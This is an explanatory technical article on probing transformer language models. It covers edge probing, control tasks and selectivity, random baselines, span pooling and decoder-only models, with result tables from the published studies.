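# Edge probing and minimum description length probing: measuring how easily linguistic information can be extracted from transformer layers

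## What a probe measures and why accuracy can mislead

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal vectors contain. A researcher runs sentences through a trained language model, collects these vectors, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from the vectors alone. The property might be whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether a phrase names a person or a company. If the probe predicts the property well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about it.

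Edge probing, which Ian Tenney and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts many such tasks into one format, in which the probe labels one span of a sentence or the relation between two spans. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept the classifier but replaced accuracy with a score measured in bits.

The basic method is a few years older. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. By 2016 researchers were doing the same with neural translation systems to see how much syntax they had learned without any explicit grammar built in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent.

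### Tokens, layers and representations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. The vector is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. It doesn't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same starting vector in "river bank" and "bank loan".

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. Each layer therefore outputs one new vector per token, and by the middle of the stack the vectors for the two "banks" can be quite different. A representation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. By convention, the lookup table counts as layer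 0, so a ten-token sentence in a 12-layer model has 130 representations.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. In a probing experiment, the researcher freezes these weights, so fitting the probe changes only the probe's own weights. Otherwise the model could learn the property during the experiment, and the result would no longer describe the original model.

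The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the representation h by a matrix A with one row per label, adds a constant for each label, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one: p = softmax(Ah + b). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers between h and the scores. With one hidden layer, the formula is p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum captures. It also gives the probe more capacity to memorize its training data.

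Most of the early evidence comes from two 2018 models, BERT and ELMo. BERT is a transformer, while ELMo is an older design, a recurrent network that processes the sentence word by word in both directions, with two contextual layers on top of its word vectors. Both raised scores on a wide range of language tasks, often simply by supplying their vectors as input to another system, but nobody could say in detail what they had learned about language. What the vectors contained was therefore a practical question, and the models were small enough for a university group to run. They are old and tiny by 2026 standards, but *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) observes that the field's understanding of how language models encode linguistic information still rests mainly on BERT, GPT-2 and their contemporaries.

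### Entropy and cross-entropy

A probe outputs a probability for each label. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, while cross-entropy depends on the probability p that the probe gives to the correct label. Each token contributes a loss of −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 1/2, two bits when p is 1/4, and zero when p is 1. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, since a p of 1/1000 gives about ten bits. The probe's cross-entropy is the average loss over all tokens, which is also the quantity that training reduces.

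In a toy corpus with four tags, half the words are nouns, a quarter are verbs, an eighth are adjectives and an eighth are adverbs. Someone who knows only that there are four tags gives each a probability of 1/4 and needs 2 bits to encode each word's tag. Someone who knows the proportions needs 1 bit for a noun, 2 for a verb and 3 for an adjective or adverb, which averages to ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. This average is the entropy of the tags, the lowest average number of bits possible without looking at the text. A probe whose cross-entropy on new text falls below 1.75 bits has extracted some information about the tags from the vectors.

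Suppose one probe always gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9, while another always gives it 0.5 and spreads the rest over the three wrong tags. Both are 100 per cent accurate, but their cross-entropies are 0.15 bits and 1 bit. Description length, the score that Voita and Titov proposed, adds up values like these.

### High scores from an untrained network

Accuracy wastes information, but a worse problem is that a score can't be called high or low without something to compare it with, as Belinkov illustrates with a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8. In part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on, a high score can be easy to get because most English words have one usual tag. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave each word its most frequent tag from the training data and got 89.9 per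 cent of the tags right without using context or a neural network.

In a more troubling comparison, they trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on tasks such as language modelling and translation, and probed the vectors for parts of speech. They applied the same probe to a randomly initialised baseline, an untrained LSTM with the same architecture and weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. Their language model trained on 63 million sentences reached 96.9 per cent accuracy. The untrained network reached 93.7 per cent, higher than every autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input) in the study.

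A random network has learned no grammar, but it mixes neighbouring words into each vector in a scrambled, consistent way. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probe, which had 1,000 hidden units and a large tagged corpus to train on, was memorising which mixtures go with which tags. Two checks support this. When they cut the probe's training data to 1 per cent, accuracy on the untrained network fell to 74.5, below the most-frequent-tag rule (81.8 on that amount of data), while accuracy on the trained one was 94.8. When they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word instead of a tag, the untrained network did better than all the trained ones. Its vectors preserve word identity very well, and with enough labelled text, a probe can predict many tags from word identity.

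The same thing happens with BERT. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares part-of-speech probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of it. Only BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than the random copies. The comparison measures only what BERT's learned weights added, so the other layers can still contain part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already available from the token vectors at layer 0 and survives a pass through random layers.

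### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained model and randomised the labels instead.

Their construction depends on the difference between word types and word tokens. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. For each type, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, following the frequencies of the real tags, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout the corpus, and "ran" as a plural noun. No language model could have learned these labels from text. To predict them, a probe has to recognise the word from its vector and store the tag that goes with it. It can only guess the tags of words missing from its training text, which limits its score.

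Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The measurements below are for the first contextual layer of ELMo, on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
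| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large one-hidden-layer probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but on the control tags the linear probe scores more than twenty points lower. The large probe gets 92.8 per cent of the control tags right even though they are arbitrary, so it could have reached 97.3 per cent on the real tags largely by memorising. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, but that probe still gets 71.2 per cent of the control tags right, so memorising may explain part of its score too.

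The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the multilayer probe combines separate signs that the word is plural and that it is a name into a category that the representation itself does not mark.

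Selectivity can distinguish representations that have nearly the same accuracy. Hewitt and Liang ran the linear probe on ELMo's second contextual layer and on an untrained recurrent network placed over ELMo's word vectors. Accuracy was 96.6 for ELMo and 96.3 for the untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 and 20.6. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer has slightly higher accuracy than the second, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower, perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from the layer nearer the input.

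### Smaller probes, less data

Both lines of work led to the same practical advice: limit the probe's size or training data. A probe needs fewer examples and weights to learn a real regularity than to memorise an arbitrary list of word labels. Under these limits, memorising no longer works well, and differences between representations become visible. The results then reflect extractability, which is how little data or probe complexity is needed to predict a label well.

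It is hard to decide how small the probe's training set should be. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the trained network leads the untrained one by 3.2 points when the probe gets all the labelled data, by 5.6 with a tenth of it, and by 20.3 with a hundredth. The networks are the same in all three cases, so a researcher who wants to report a single figure for the advantage of training has no principled way to choose one.

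Probe size raises the same problem. Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting their probes and found none that worked over a broad range of settings. Dropout, then the most popular method, switches off random units during training, and it did not reliably help. Ten hidden units suited part-of-speech tagging. For predicting which word each word grammatically depends on, they settled on 50 units for one probe and a penalty on large weights for another. Cutting the training data had worked for tagging, but here it badly hurt accuracy on the real task. They chose these settings by hand, using selectivity as a guide. Voita and Titov took this hand-tuning as their starting point because they thought the score should include the effort a probe needs.

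### What random labels fail to isolate

Choosing a probe by its selectivity makes sense only if control accuracy measures the probe's own contribution, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks do not resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time. The best possible solver of a control task therefore memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, thus compares two different kinds of problem. Hewitt and Liang's own dependency results illustrate the risk. Their control task always attached a given word in the same way, either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.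 A one-hidden-layer probe scored 93.0 on this task and 92.3 on real dependencies. The resulting selectivity of −0.7 is hard to interpret as a measure of the syntactic information in ELMo, since an amount of information cannot be negative.

Li and Subramani found a related case in 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. They probed for inflection (such as past tense or plural) and for the lexeme, the base form of a word ("walk" for "walked"). Inflection gave high accuracy and selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. Lexeme accuracy was also high in the early layers, between 0.8 and 1.0, but selectivity was near zero in every layer. They attributed this to surface correlation. A less damning reading is that a word's form almost determines its lexeme, so the task is close to a lookup by word type, and a control task made of such lookups will be about as easy. Selectivity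 therefore seems bound to be low for any property of this sort, however clearly the model represents it.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, analyzed the comparison between control and real tasks using cross-entropy instead of accuracy. The gap in cross-entropy between the two tasks equals, up to a constant, the information that the representation carries about the real labels, plus an error that depends on how unequally the two probes fit their data. The error is small if both probes fit about equally well. But the derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. This looks wrong when the labels are tied to word types, because a vector that identifies the word also identifies its control label.

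*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compares two ordinary probes on GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, with a method that has no separate classifier. This method gives GPT-2 the sentence and the word in question as text, preceded by trainable vectors that act as extra tokens, and takes the label from the model's next-token prediction. The paper tests all three methods on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

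| Method | Real tags, trained | Control tags, trained | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, random | Control tags, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three methods on selectivity but best on the random-network test, where it scores barely above the 12.6 per cent that comes from always answering with the most common tag, and so appears to learn almost nothing by itself. The two rankings differ because control accuracy depends partly on the network. If it reflected only the probe's capacity to memorise, it would stay about the same whichever network supplied the vectors. The control columns show that it drops for every method when the random network replaces the trained one, from 69.6 to 45.7 for the multilayer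 probe, because a trained model makes words easier to tell apart.

This is a strong argument against treating control accuracy as a property of the probe, but it doesn't show that a random network is a better baseline. Li and colleagues suggest that prompting may fail on a random network because it works through the model's own layers, where random weights obscure the signal. That leaves open how much prompting learns in a trained model. Random baselines also vary a good deal between experiments. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM scored 93.7 on parts of speech, while this untrained GPT-2 scored at most 47.9, though the two experiments used different architectures, corpora and lengths of probe training.

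Researchers still use random labels, sometimes in a weaker form. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from its vectors while it is still working on a multiple-choice question. An identical probe trained on random labels predicted that answer no better than chance. If those labels were assigned at random to each question, the probe would score at chance on new questions whatever its capacity, so the result would not show whether it could memorise. Hewitt and Liang's labels do test memorisation, because they are assigned to words and the same words reappear in the test data.

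That reliance on recurring words also limits where control tasks apply. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six languages. Named entities often span several words, and they saw no obvious way to assign random labels to them, so for that task they compared each model with a randomly reinitialised copy instead. Most edge probing tasks also have labels that often span several words.

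## Setting up an edge probing task

Part-of-speech tagging needs one vector and one label per word, but many other linguistic annotations label a phrase of several words or, as with semantic roles, connect a verb to a phrase elsewhere in the sentence. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) wanted one classifier design for all of these annotations. They treat an annotated sentence as a graph whose nodes are stretches of text, split the graph into single labelled edges, and train a probe to label each edge independently.

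### From an annotated sentence to edges

An edge consists of a span s⁽¹⁾, an optional second span s⁽²⁾, and a set of zero or more labels. A span [i, j) starts at token i and stops just before token j, counting from zero. In the 2019 paper's example sentence, "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand," "The" is token 0, "Disney" is token 4, and "brand" is token 11. Five kinds of annotation become edges as follows.

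| Task | Span 1 | Span 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | [11, 12) "brand" | none | NN (singular noun) |
| Constituents | [8, 12) "is a global brand" | none | VP (verb phrase) |
| Entities | [4, 5) "Disney" | none | Organization |
| Semantic roles | [5, 6) "is" | [0, 5) "The important thing about Disney" | Arg1 |
| Coreference | [4, 5) "Disney" | [7, 8) "it" | True |

A constituent is a phrase that forms a unit in the grammatical tree of the sentence. Semantic roles record who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is Arg0, the one who pushes, and John is Arg1, the one who is pushed. With the verb "is", Arg1 marks the thing the sentence describes. The coreference task is to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

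Each sentence contains many edges, one for every word in part-of-speech tagging and one for every phrase in constituent labelling. About 116,000 training sentences yield 2.1 million part-of-speech edges and 1.9 million constituent edges. For coreference, the corpus includes only pairs of mentions that refer to the same thing, so Tenney and colleagues used all other pairs as negative examples.

The full suite has eight tasks and ten datasets. Five tasks use OntoNotes 5.0, a large hand-annotated corpus.

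| Task | Dataset | Labels | Training edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | OntoNotes 5.0 | 48 | 2.1 million |
| Constituents | OntoNotes 5.0 | 30 | 1.9 million |
| Dependencies | English Web Treebank | 49 | 204,000 |
| Entities | OntoNotes 5.0 | 18 | 128,000 |
| Semantic roles | OntoNotes 5.0 | 66 | 599,000 |
| Coreference | OntoNotes 5.0 | 2 | 248,000 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | Definite Pronoun Resolution | 2 | 1,800 |
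| Proto-roles (SPR1) | Penn Treebank sentences | 18 | 7,600 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | English Web Treebank sentences | 20 | 4,900 |
| Relations | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 19 | 6,900 |

Dependency labelling identifies the grammatical relation between a word and its head, the word it depends on, such as subject or object. Proto-roles split a semantic role into separate properties, such as whether Mary was aware of pushing in "Mary pushed John". Several of these properties can be true at once. The Winograd set contains pronouns that grammar alone can't resolve. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", only the meaning shows that "they" refers to the characters. Relation classification identifies how two nouns are related, such as by cause and effect.

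The largest dataset has more than a thousand times as many training edges as the smallest, so a low score on proto-roles or Winograd pronouns may partly reflect a shortage of training data.

### The probe

The input is the frozen vector hᵢ for every token inside the spans. A linear projection first reduces each vector to 256 numbers:

vᵢ = A hᵢ + b

This projection makes models with different vector sizes comparable. When the task has two spans, each has its own A and b, because the useful information in a verb may differ from that in its argument.

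Spans vary in length, but the classifier needs an input of fixed size. The probe therefore pools the vectors in each span using learned attention. It computes a score for each token with a trained vector w, turns the scores into weights that sum to one within the span, and adds up the weighted vectors:

zᵢ = w · vᵢ

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

r = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Both sums run only over tokens in the span. If the four tokens of "is a global brand" had scores of 2, 0, 0 and 1, their weights would be about 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.22, and the verb "is" would contribute most to r. Shuffling the vectors inside a span would not change r, so the probe can learn about word order only from what the vectors already encode.

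For a two-span task the probe then joins r⁽¹⁾ and r⁽²⁾ end to end and passes them to a two-layer network with output u. A final layer computes a separate probability for each label ℓ:

p_ℓ = σ(W u + c)_ℓ, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training minimises binary cross-entropy, which scores each label as a separate yes-or-no decision. If y_ℓ is 1 when label ℓ is correct and 0 otherwise, the loss for one edge is −Σ_ℓ [y_ℓ log p_ℓ + (1 − y_ℓ) log(1 − p_ℓ)].

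The score is micro-averaged F1. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are right, recall is the share of correct labels that the probe predicts, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Micro-averaging pools the counts over all edges and labels before computing F1, so frequent labels affect the score more than rare ones.

Tenney and colleagues intended the probe to have little expressive power, but it is not small. For a 768-dimensional BERT vector, the projection alone has about 197,000 weights per span, while an entire linear probe with 48 labels has about 37,000. Hewitt and Liang's experiments showed how much a probe with a hidden layer can memorise. Tenney and colleagues' 2019 study has no control tasks and relies on baselines to address this problem.

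Training settings also affect the probe's scores. In *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) reused the design and got noticeably better scores after raising the initial learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005. The 2019 scores may therefore understate what the same probe can extract.

### Why the probe receives only the spans

Many earlier probing studies represented a whole sentence as a single vector. If a probe predicted a property of a word from that vector, researchers could not tell whether the information was located at that word or spread over the rest of the sentence.

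In edge probing, the classifier for the coreference example receives only the vectors of "Disney" and "it". At layer 0, these two vectors are the same in every sentence that contains the words. To distinguish this sentence from one where "it" means the weather, the probe must use information that the model has moved into the two vectors from the surrounding words. The probe has no other access to the surrounding text, so comparing contextual with context-free vectors isolates the effect of that information.

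### What it means to supply the correct spans

The dataset also gives the probe the location of each span. A working parser or entity recogniser has to find phrases before labelling them, and finding them is often harder. Tenney and colleagues left this step out to isolate single phenomena and use one metric throughout. They warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that both find and label phrases.

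This restriction limits what a high score shows. In dependency labelling, the probe receives a word and its correct head and only has to name the relation between them. With BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT, it reaches 95.4 F1. The relation is therefore easy to extract once the correct pair is given, but the result doesn't establish that a probe could recover the tree from the vectors. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) reimplemented five of the tasks in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* and make the same point about semantic role labelling, which they say becomes substantially simpler when the probe is given the spans.

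Toshniwal and colleagues added two tasks that partly test whether a probe can find spans, rather than only label them. In constituent detection, the probe has to say whether a span is a constituent, and each real constituent is matched with a random false span of the same length. In mention detection, it has to say whether a span refers to an entity, with five false spans for every true one. Methods that combine all the tokens of a span did best at deciding whether two mentions corefer. For detecting mentions, methods based on the first and last tokens did well, and learned attention pooling did worse than a plain average. A set-up tuned for labelling can therefore work poorly for finding structure. Both detection tasks are still easier than parsing, where a program has to choose among all possible spans and make the choices fit together.

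### What each baseline rules out

The lexical baseline trains the same probe on context-free vectors to measure how well it can do from the words in the spans alone. For ELMo, the baseline averages 75.4 F1 over the suite, against 84.4 for the full model. Context clearly helps on constituents, where the full model gains 15.4 points (from 69.1 to 84.6, with the gain calculated before rounding). On the SPR2 proto-roles, it gains only 1.0 point, from 82.1 to 83.1. Each of those two scores has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±1, so the gain is too small to establish that context helps on SPR2. Without the baseline, the full model's scores of 83.1 on SPR2 and 84.6 on constituents would look like equally good evidence that it uses context.

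A gain over the lexical baseline might still come from a word's immediate neighbours, since a determiner before it or a preposition after it provides a lot of information about it. To test this, Tenney and colleagues replaced the projection in the lexical probe with a convolution, a layer that computes each token's vector from a small window around it. Averaged over tasks, a window of one neighbour on each side closed 72 per cent of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo. Two neighbours on each side closed 79 per cent, and with that window the convolutional probe matched ELMo on constituents. A larger gap remained on coreference, proto-roles and the less central semantic roles, such as purpose and cause.

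The comparison with the convolution shows that local context is enough to label constituents this well. Tenney and colleagues go slightly further than this evidence when they conclude that most of what ELMo encodes about constituents is local. The convolution learned from the labels, while ELMo had never been trained on them, so ELMo could reach the same score in another way.

Testing distant word pairs is a more direct test of long-range information. In dependency labelling, full ELMo's F1 score was only 7 points lower for words eight tokens apart than for adjacent words, while the convolutions' scores fell quickly with distance.

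The architecture could also produce a gain, as Zhang and Bowman's untrained network showed. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which mix a vector's entries without changing its length. This network beat the lexical baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70 per cent of the full model's average gain of 9.1 points, so random mixing accounted for less than 3 points.

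The strength of a random baseline depends on which weights it replaces. Samuel and colleagues report an average of 73.1 for a randomly initialised model on their five tasks, against 93.8 for the 12-layer BERT-base. BERT-base's trained word vectors alone averaged 81.9 on the same tasks in 2019. The implementations differ, but a model with random word vectors looks much easier to beat than the trained word vectors, and beating it is weak evidence that a model encodes context.

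ELMo gained 22.1 points on relation classification, the most of any task, even though the task is supposed to require reasoning about meaning. Tenney and colleagues suspected that keywords explained the gain, since a sentence that contains "caused" probably describes a cause and an effect. To test this, they gave the lexical probe a bag of words, a list of the words in the sentence without their order. This closed over 70 per cent of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo. Most of the gain could therefore come from vectors that record which words occur nearby, without representing how the two nouns relate. The bag of words closed 20 to 50 per cent of the gap for entities and much less on the other tasks.

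### The 2019 results

The study covered CoVe, ELMo, GPT and BERT. CoVe is a recurrent network trained to translate English into German, and GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, is a 12-layer transformer trained to predict the next word. The scores below for ELMo, GPT and BERT come from scalar mixing, a learned weighted sum of all layers.

| Task | CoVe | ELMo, lexical | ELMo | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
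|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.0 | 90.4 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 81.6 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 83.6 | 80.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Entities | 90.3 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 80.4 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 79.2 | 75.3 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 54.3 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 61.4 |
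| SPR1 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| SPR2 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Relations | 60.6 | 55.7 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| Average | 78.1 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 |

The main conclusion in 2019 was that contextual vectors improve on word vectors mostly in syntax and only a little in semantics. Semantic roles fit this pattern, since ELMo gained 19.0 points on the core roles, which follow the grammar closely, compared with 8.8 on roles such as purpose, cause and negation.

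However, comparing gains in F1 points favours tasks where the lexical baseline is low, and the results look different when measured by the share of the baseline's errors removed. BERT-large removes 58 per cent of these errors on constituents and 65 per cent on OntoNotes coreference, where the score rises from 75.7 to 91.4. The suite counts coreference as a semantic task, so the divide between syntax and semantics fits ELMo better than BERT. Proto-roles still fit the divide, since BERT-large removes only 14 per cent of the errors on SPR2.

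The one notable Winograd score, 61.4, has an interval of about ±6. Individual runs scored either in the mid-50s or in the high 60s, so the result is weak evidence at most.

The choice of layers given to the probe also changed one of the study's findings. In the first version, the GPT probe received only the top layer and the word vectors, while the ELMo probe received a mixture of all layers, and ELMo scored higher overall. With scalar mixing for both, the two models tie at 84.4.

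### Subwords and span vectors

Setting up an edge probing task for a different kind of model means repeating several of these choices, starting with how to match the annotated spans to the model's tokens. Annotators marked spans over words, but a model's tokenizer may split a word into subwords. "Pineapples" is one token in the annotation but may become "pinea" and "pples" in the model, which also shifts the index of every later token. Tenney and colleagues aligned the two versions character by character, using the smallest number of edits that turns one string into the other, and took the first and last subwords that overlap the original span. Many current tokenizers report the character positions of each token, which makes alignment simpler. If the alignment is wrong, the probe trains on the wrong vectors without raising an error.

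After locating the span, the experimenter must choose whether to pool its vectors or use just one. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine methods on two multilingual models. The choice mattered most for grammatical case in Finnish nouns, which the word's ending usually marks. Using vectors from the sixth layer of multilingual BERT, a probe on the first subword was right 33.0 per cent of the time and a probe on the last subword 90.7 per cent. In the morphological tasks, a probe that learned its own weights gave the last subword the most weight for more than 80 per cent of words. The choice made little difference for named entities. The problem is less visible in English, because multilingual BERT splits only 14 per cent of English words but 67 per cent of Finnish ones.

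Toshniwal and colleagues tried six ways of combining the token vectors in a span into one vector on eight frozen models, and found that the method mattered more than the model. Taking the maximum of each vector component over the span was the most reliable across tasks. Plain averaging trailed the best method by more than 10 F1 points on constituent labelling, but by less than half a point when they fine-tuned the model along with the probe. Edge probing keeps the model frozen, so the model can't adjust to a bad pooling method, and the probe's scores partly reflect which method was used.

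Recent studies often take a single token anyway. Li and Subramani used the last subword of each word in all their models, citing earlier evidence that word-level meaning collects there. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) applies span probing to the written reasoning of large language models, with eight labels for the operation each span performs, and its main results use the middle token of the span. Using a single token takes little compute and is easy to describe, but a low score may mean either that the information is missing from the span or that it sits at a different token. Running the probe with at least one pooling method as well would distinguish between these explanations.

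### Sigmoid or softmax, micro or macro

Most tasks in the suite allow exactly one label per edge, and such tasks usually use a softmax output. Tenney and colleagues instead used a separate sigmoid for each label. This suits proto-roles, where several labels can be correct at once, and lets a researcher study one label without interference from the others. But for a single-label task, the outputs do not form a probability distribution over the labels, so the probe can give high probability to both "noun" and "verb", or to neither. A softmax is the natural choice for single-label tasks whenever the probabilities themselves matter, as they do for description length.

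In *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied edge probing to BERT-base, the encoder-decoder model T5-base and Llama-3-8B. They used softmax-style cross-entropy for the single-label tasks and binary cross-entropy for the rest, and they reported macro-averaged F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each label. If a dataset has 95 noun phrases and 5 fragments, a probe that labels everything a noun phrase gets a micro F1 of 95 but a macro F1 of about 49, because its F1 on fragments is zero.

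BERT-base has a micro F1 of 91.3 on semantic roles in the 2019 study and a macro F1 of 26.2 in the 2025 study, which used 138 role labels, many of them presumably rare. On coreference, which has only two labels, the scores are 90.2 and 89.1. Other parts of the set-up also changed, but the switch from micro to macro averaging probably explains much of the drop on semantic roles. Macro F1 is informative about rare labels, but it can't be meaningfully compared with a micro F1 from another paper.

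Micro F1 has the opposite weakness. It barely separates models that are fairly good. Samuel and colleagues trained a BERT-like model on 100 million words, and it averaged 95.3 on edge probing. A version trained for a quarter as many steps still averaged 95.0. But its accuracy fell from 64.4 to 58.6 on HANS, which tests whether a fine-tuned model relies on superficial shortcuts in sentence pairs.

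### Decoder-only models

BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the vector for any token can draw on the whole sentence. Most large language models are decoder-only and are trained to predict the next token, so a causal mask limits each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens. In the example sentence, such a model's vector for "Disney" can't draw on "is that it is a global brand".

How much this matters depends on the edge. For "Disney" and "it", the later vector can include information about the earlier word, and the probe receives both vectors. An entity label has only one span, and its vector can't include evidence that comes after the name. Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, counted the grammatical dependencies of labelled spans in four datasets and found that the share pointing to the right was 59 per cent for named entities, 52 per cent for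 short phrases, 41 per cent for words that signal events, and 40 per cent for the aspects of a restaurant that a review mentions.

The 2019 study provides a test of the mask's effect, since Tenney and colleagues probed GPT, a decoder-only model, with its mask in place. GPT scores about 2 points below BERT-base, which has a similar architecture, on average and 3.7 points below it on entities. But the two models' lexical baselines, which involve no attention, already differ by 2.3 points on entities. The models also differ in training text and objective, so the mask explains at most part of the gap.

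*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 147 probing studies of syntax. In its regression on 1,577 reported accuracy scores, using a causal model makes no significant difference. This result averages over studies that chose their own models and tasks, so it can't rule out a sizeable effect on a particular kind of edge.

Removing the mask is a one-line change, but it gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on frozen models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using linear probes for part of speech, short phrases and named entities. With the mask in place, these models beat a strong but much smaller bidirectional encoder. Removing it made the scores much worse in most cases, though Mistral-7B improved slightly on entities. Training the models for 1,000 steps to predict hidden tokens from the context on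 both sides then improved scores on every task, including by 4 to 5 per cent on short phrases.

Whether that adaptation is acceptable depends on what the probe is for. BehnamGhader and colleagues argue that it teaches the model only how to use later tokens, since the training text was Wikipedia, which the model had presumably seen before. That is plausible, but the adaptation changes the weights, so a probing result describes the adapted model. The extra information is an artefact if the goal is to learn what the original model computes while it writes text, but an improvement if the goal is to get the best vectors for labelling.

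Zhou and colleagues used an adapted model, a version of Llama-3-8B converted with the LLM2Vec method, and represented each span by its first token. Although Llama is much larger than BERT-base, it averages 58.8 macro F1 against BERT-base's 62.9. Llama is slightly ahead on constituents and dependencies but far behind on entities, at 69.6 against 85.9.

This is weak evidence that Llama encodes less about names, because several design choices put Llama at a disadvantage. The main results use only the final layer, which in this type of model mostly predicts the next token. LLM2Vec's adaptation also predicts a masked token from the vector at the previous position, so the final vector at the first token of a name may hold more about the second token than about the first. The method as Zhou and colleagues describe it also includes a last step that trains the model to produce good vectors for whole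 sentences, and BehnamGhader and colleagues found that this step lowers scores on word-level tasks.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, kept the causal mask but changed the input. They turned each semantic role into a question, such as "Who took a walk?" for "The dog took a long walk in the park", and placed it before the sentence. When the model reaches "dog", it can attend to the question but not to the words after "dog". The probe consists of two trained vectors that score every token as a possible start or end of the answer, so it has to find the span, a step that edge probing leaves out.

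They trained four small models of up to 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings. With its weights frozen, the largest model reached an F1 of 44.7, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. The same network with random weights reached 26.1, and full fine-tuning reached 65.8. Pretraining added 18.6 points over random weights, and updating the model's own weights added another 21.1.

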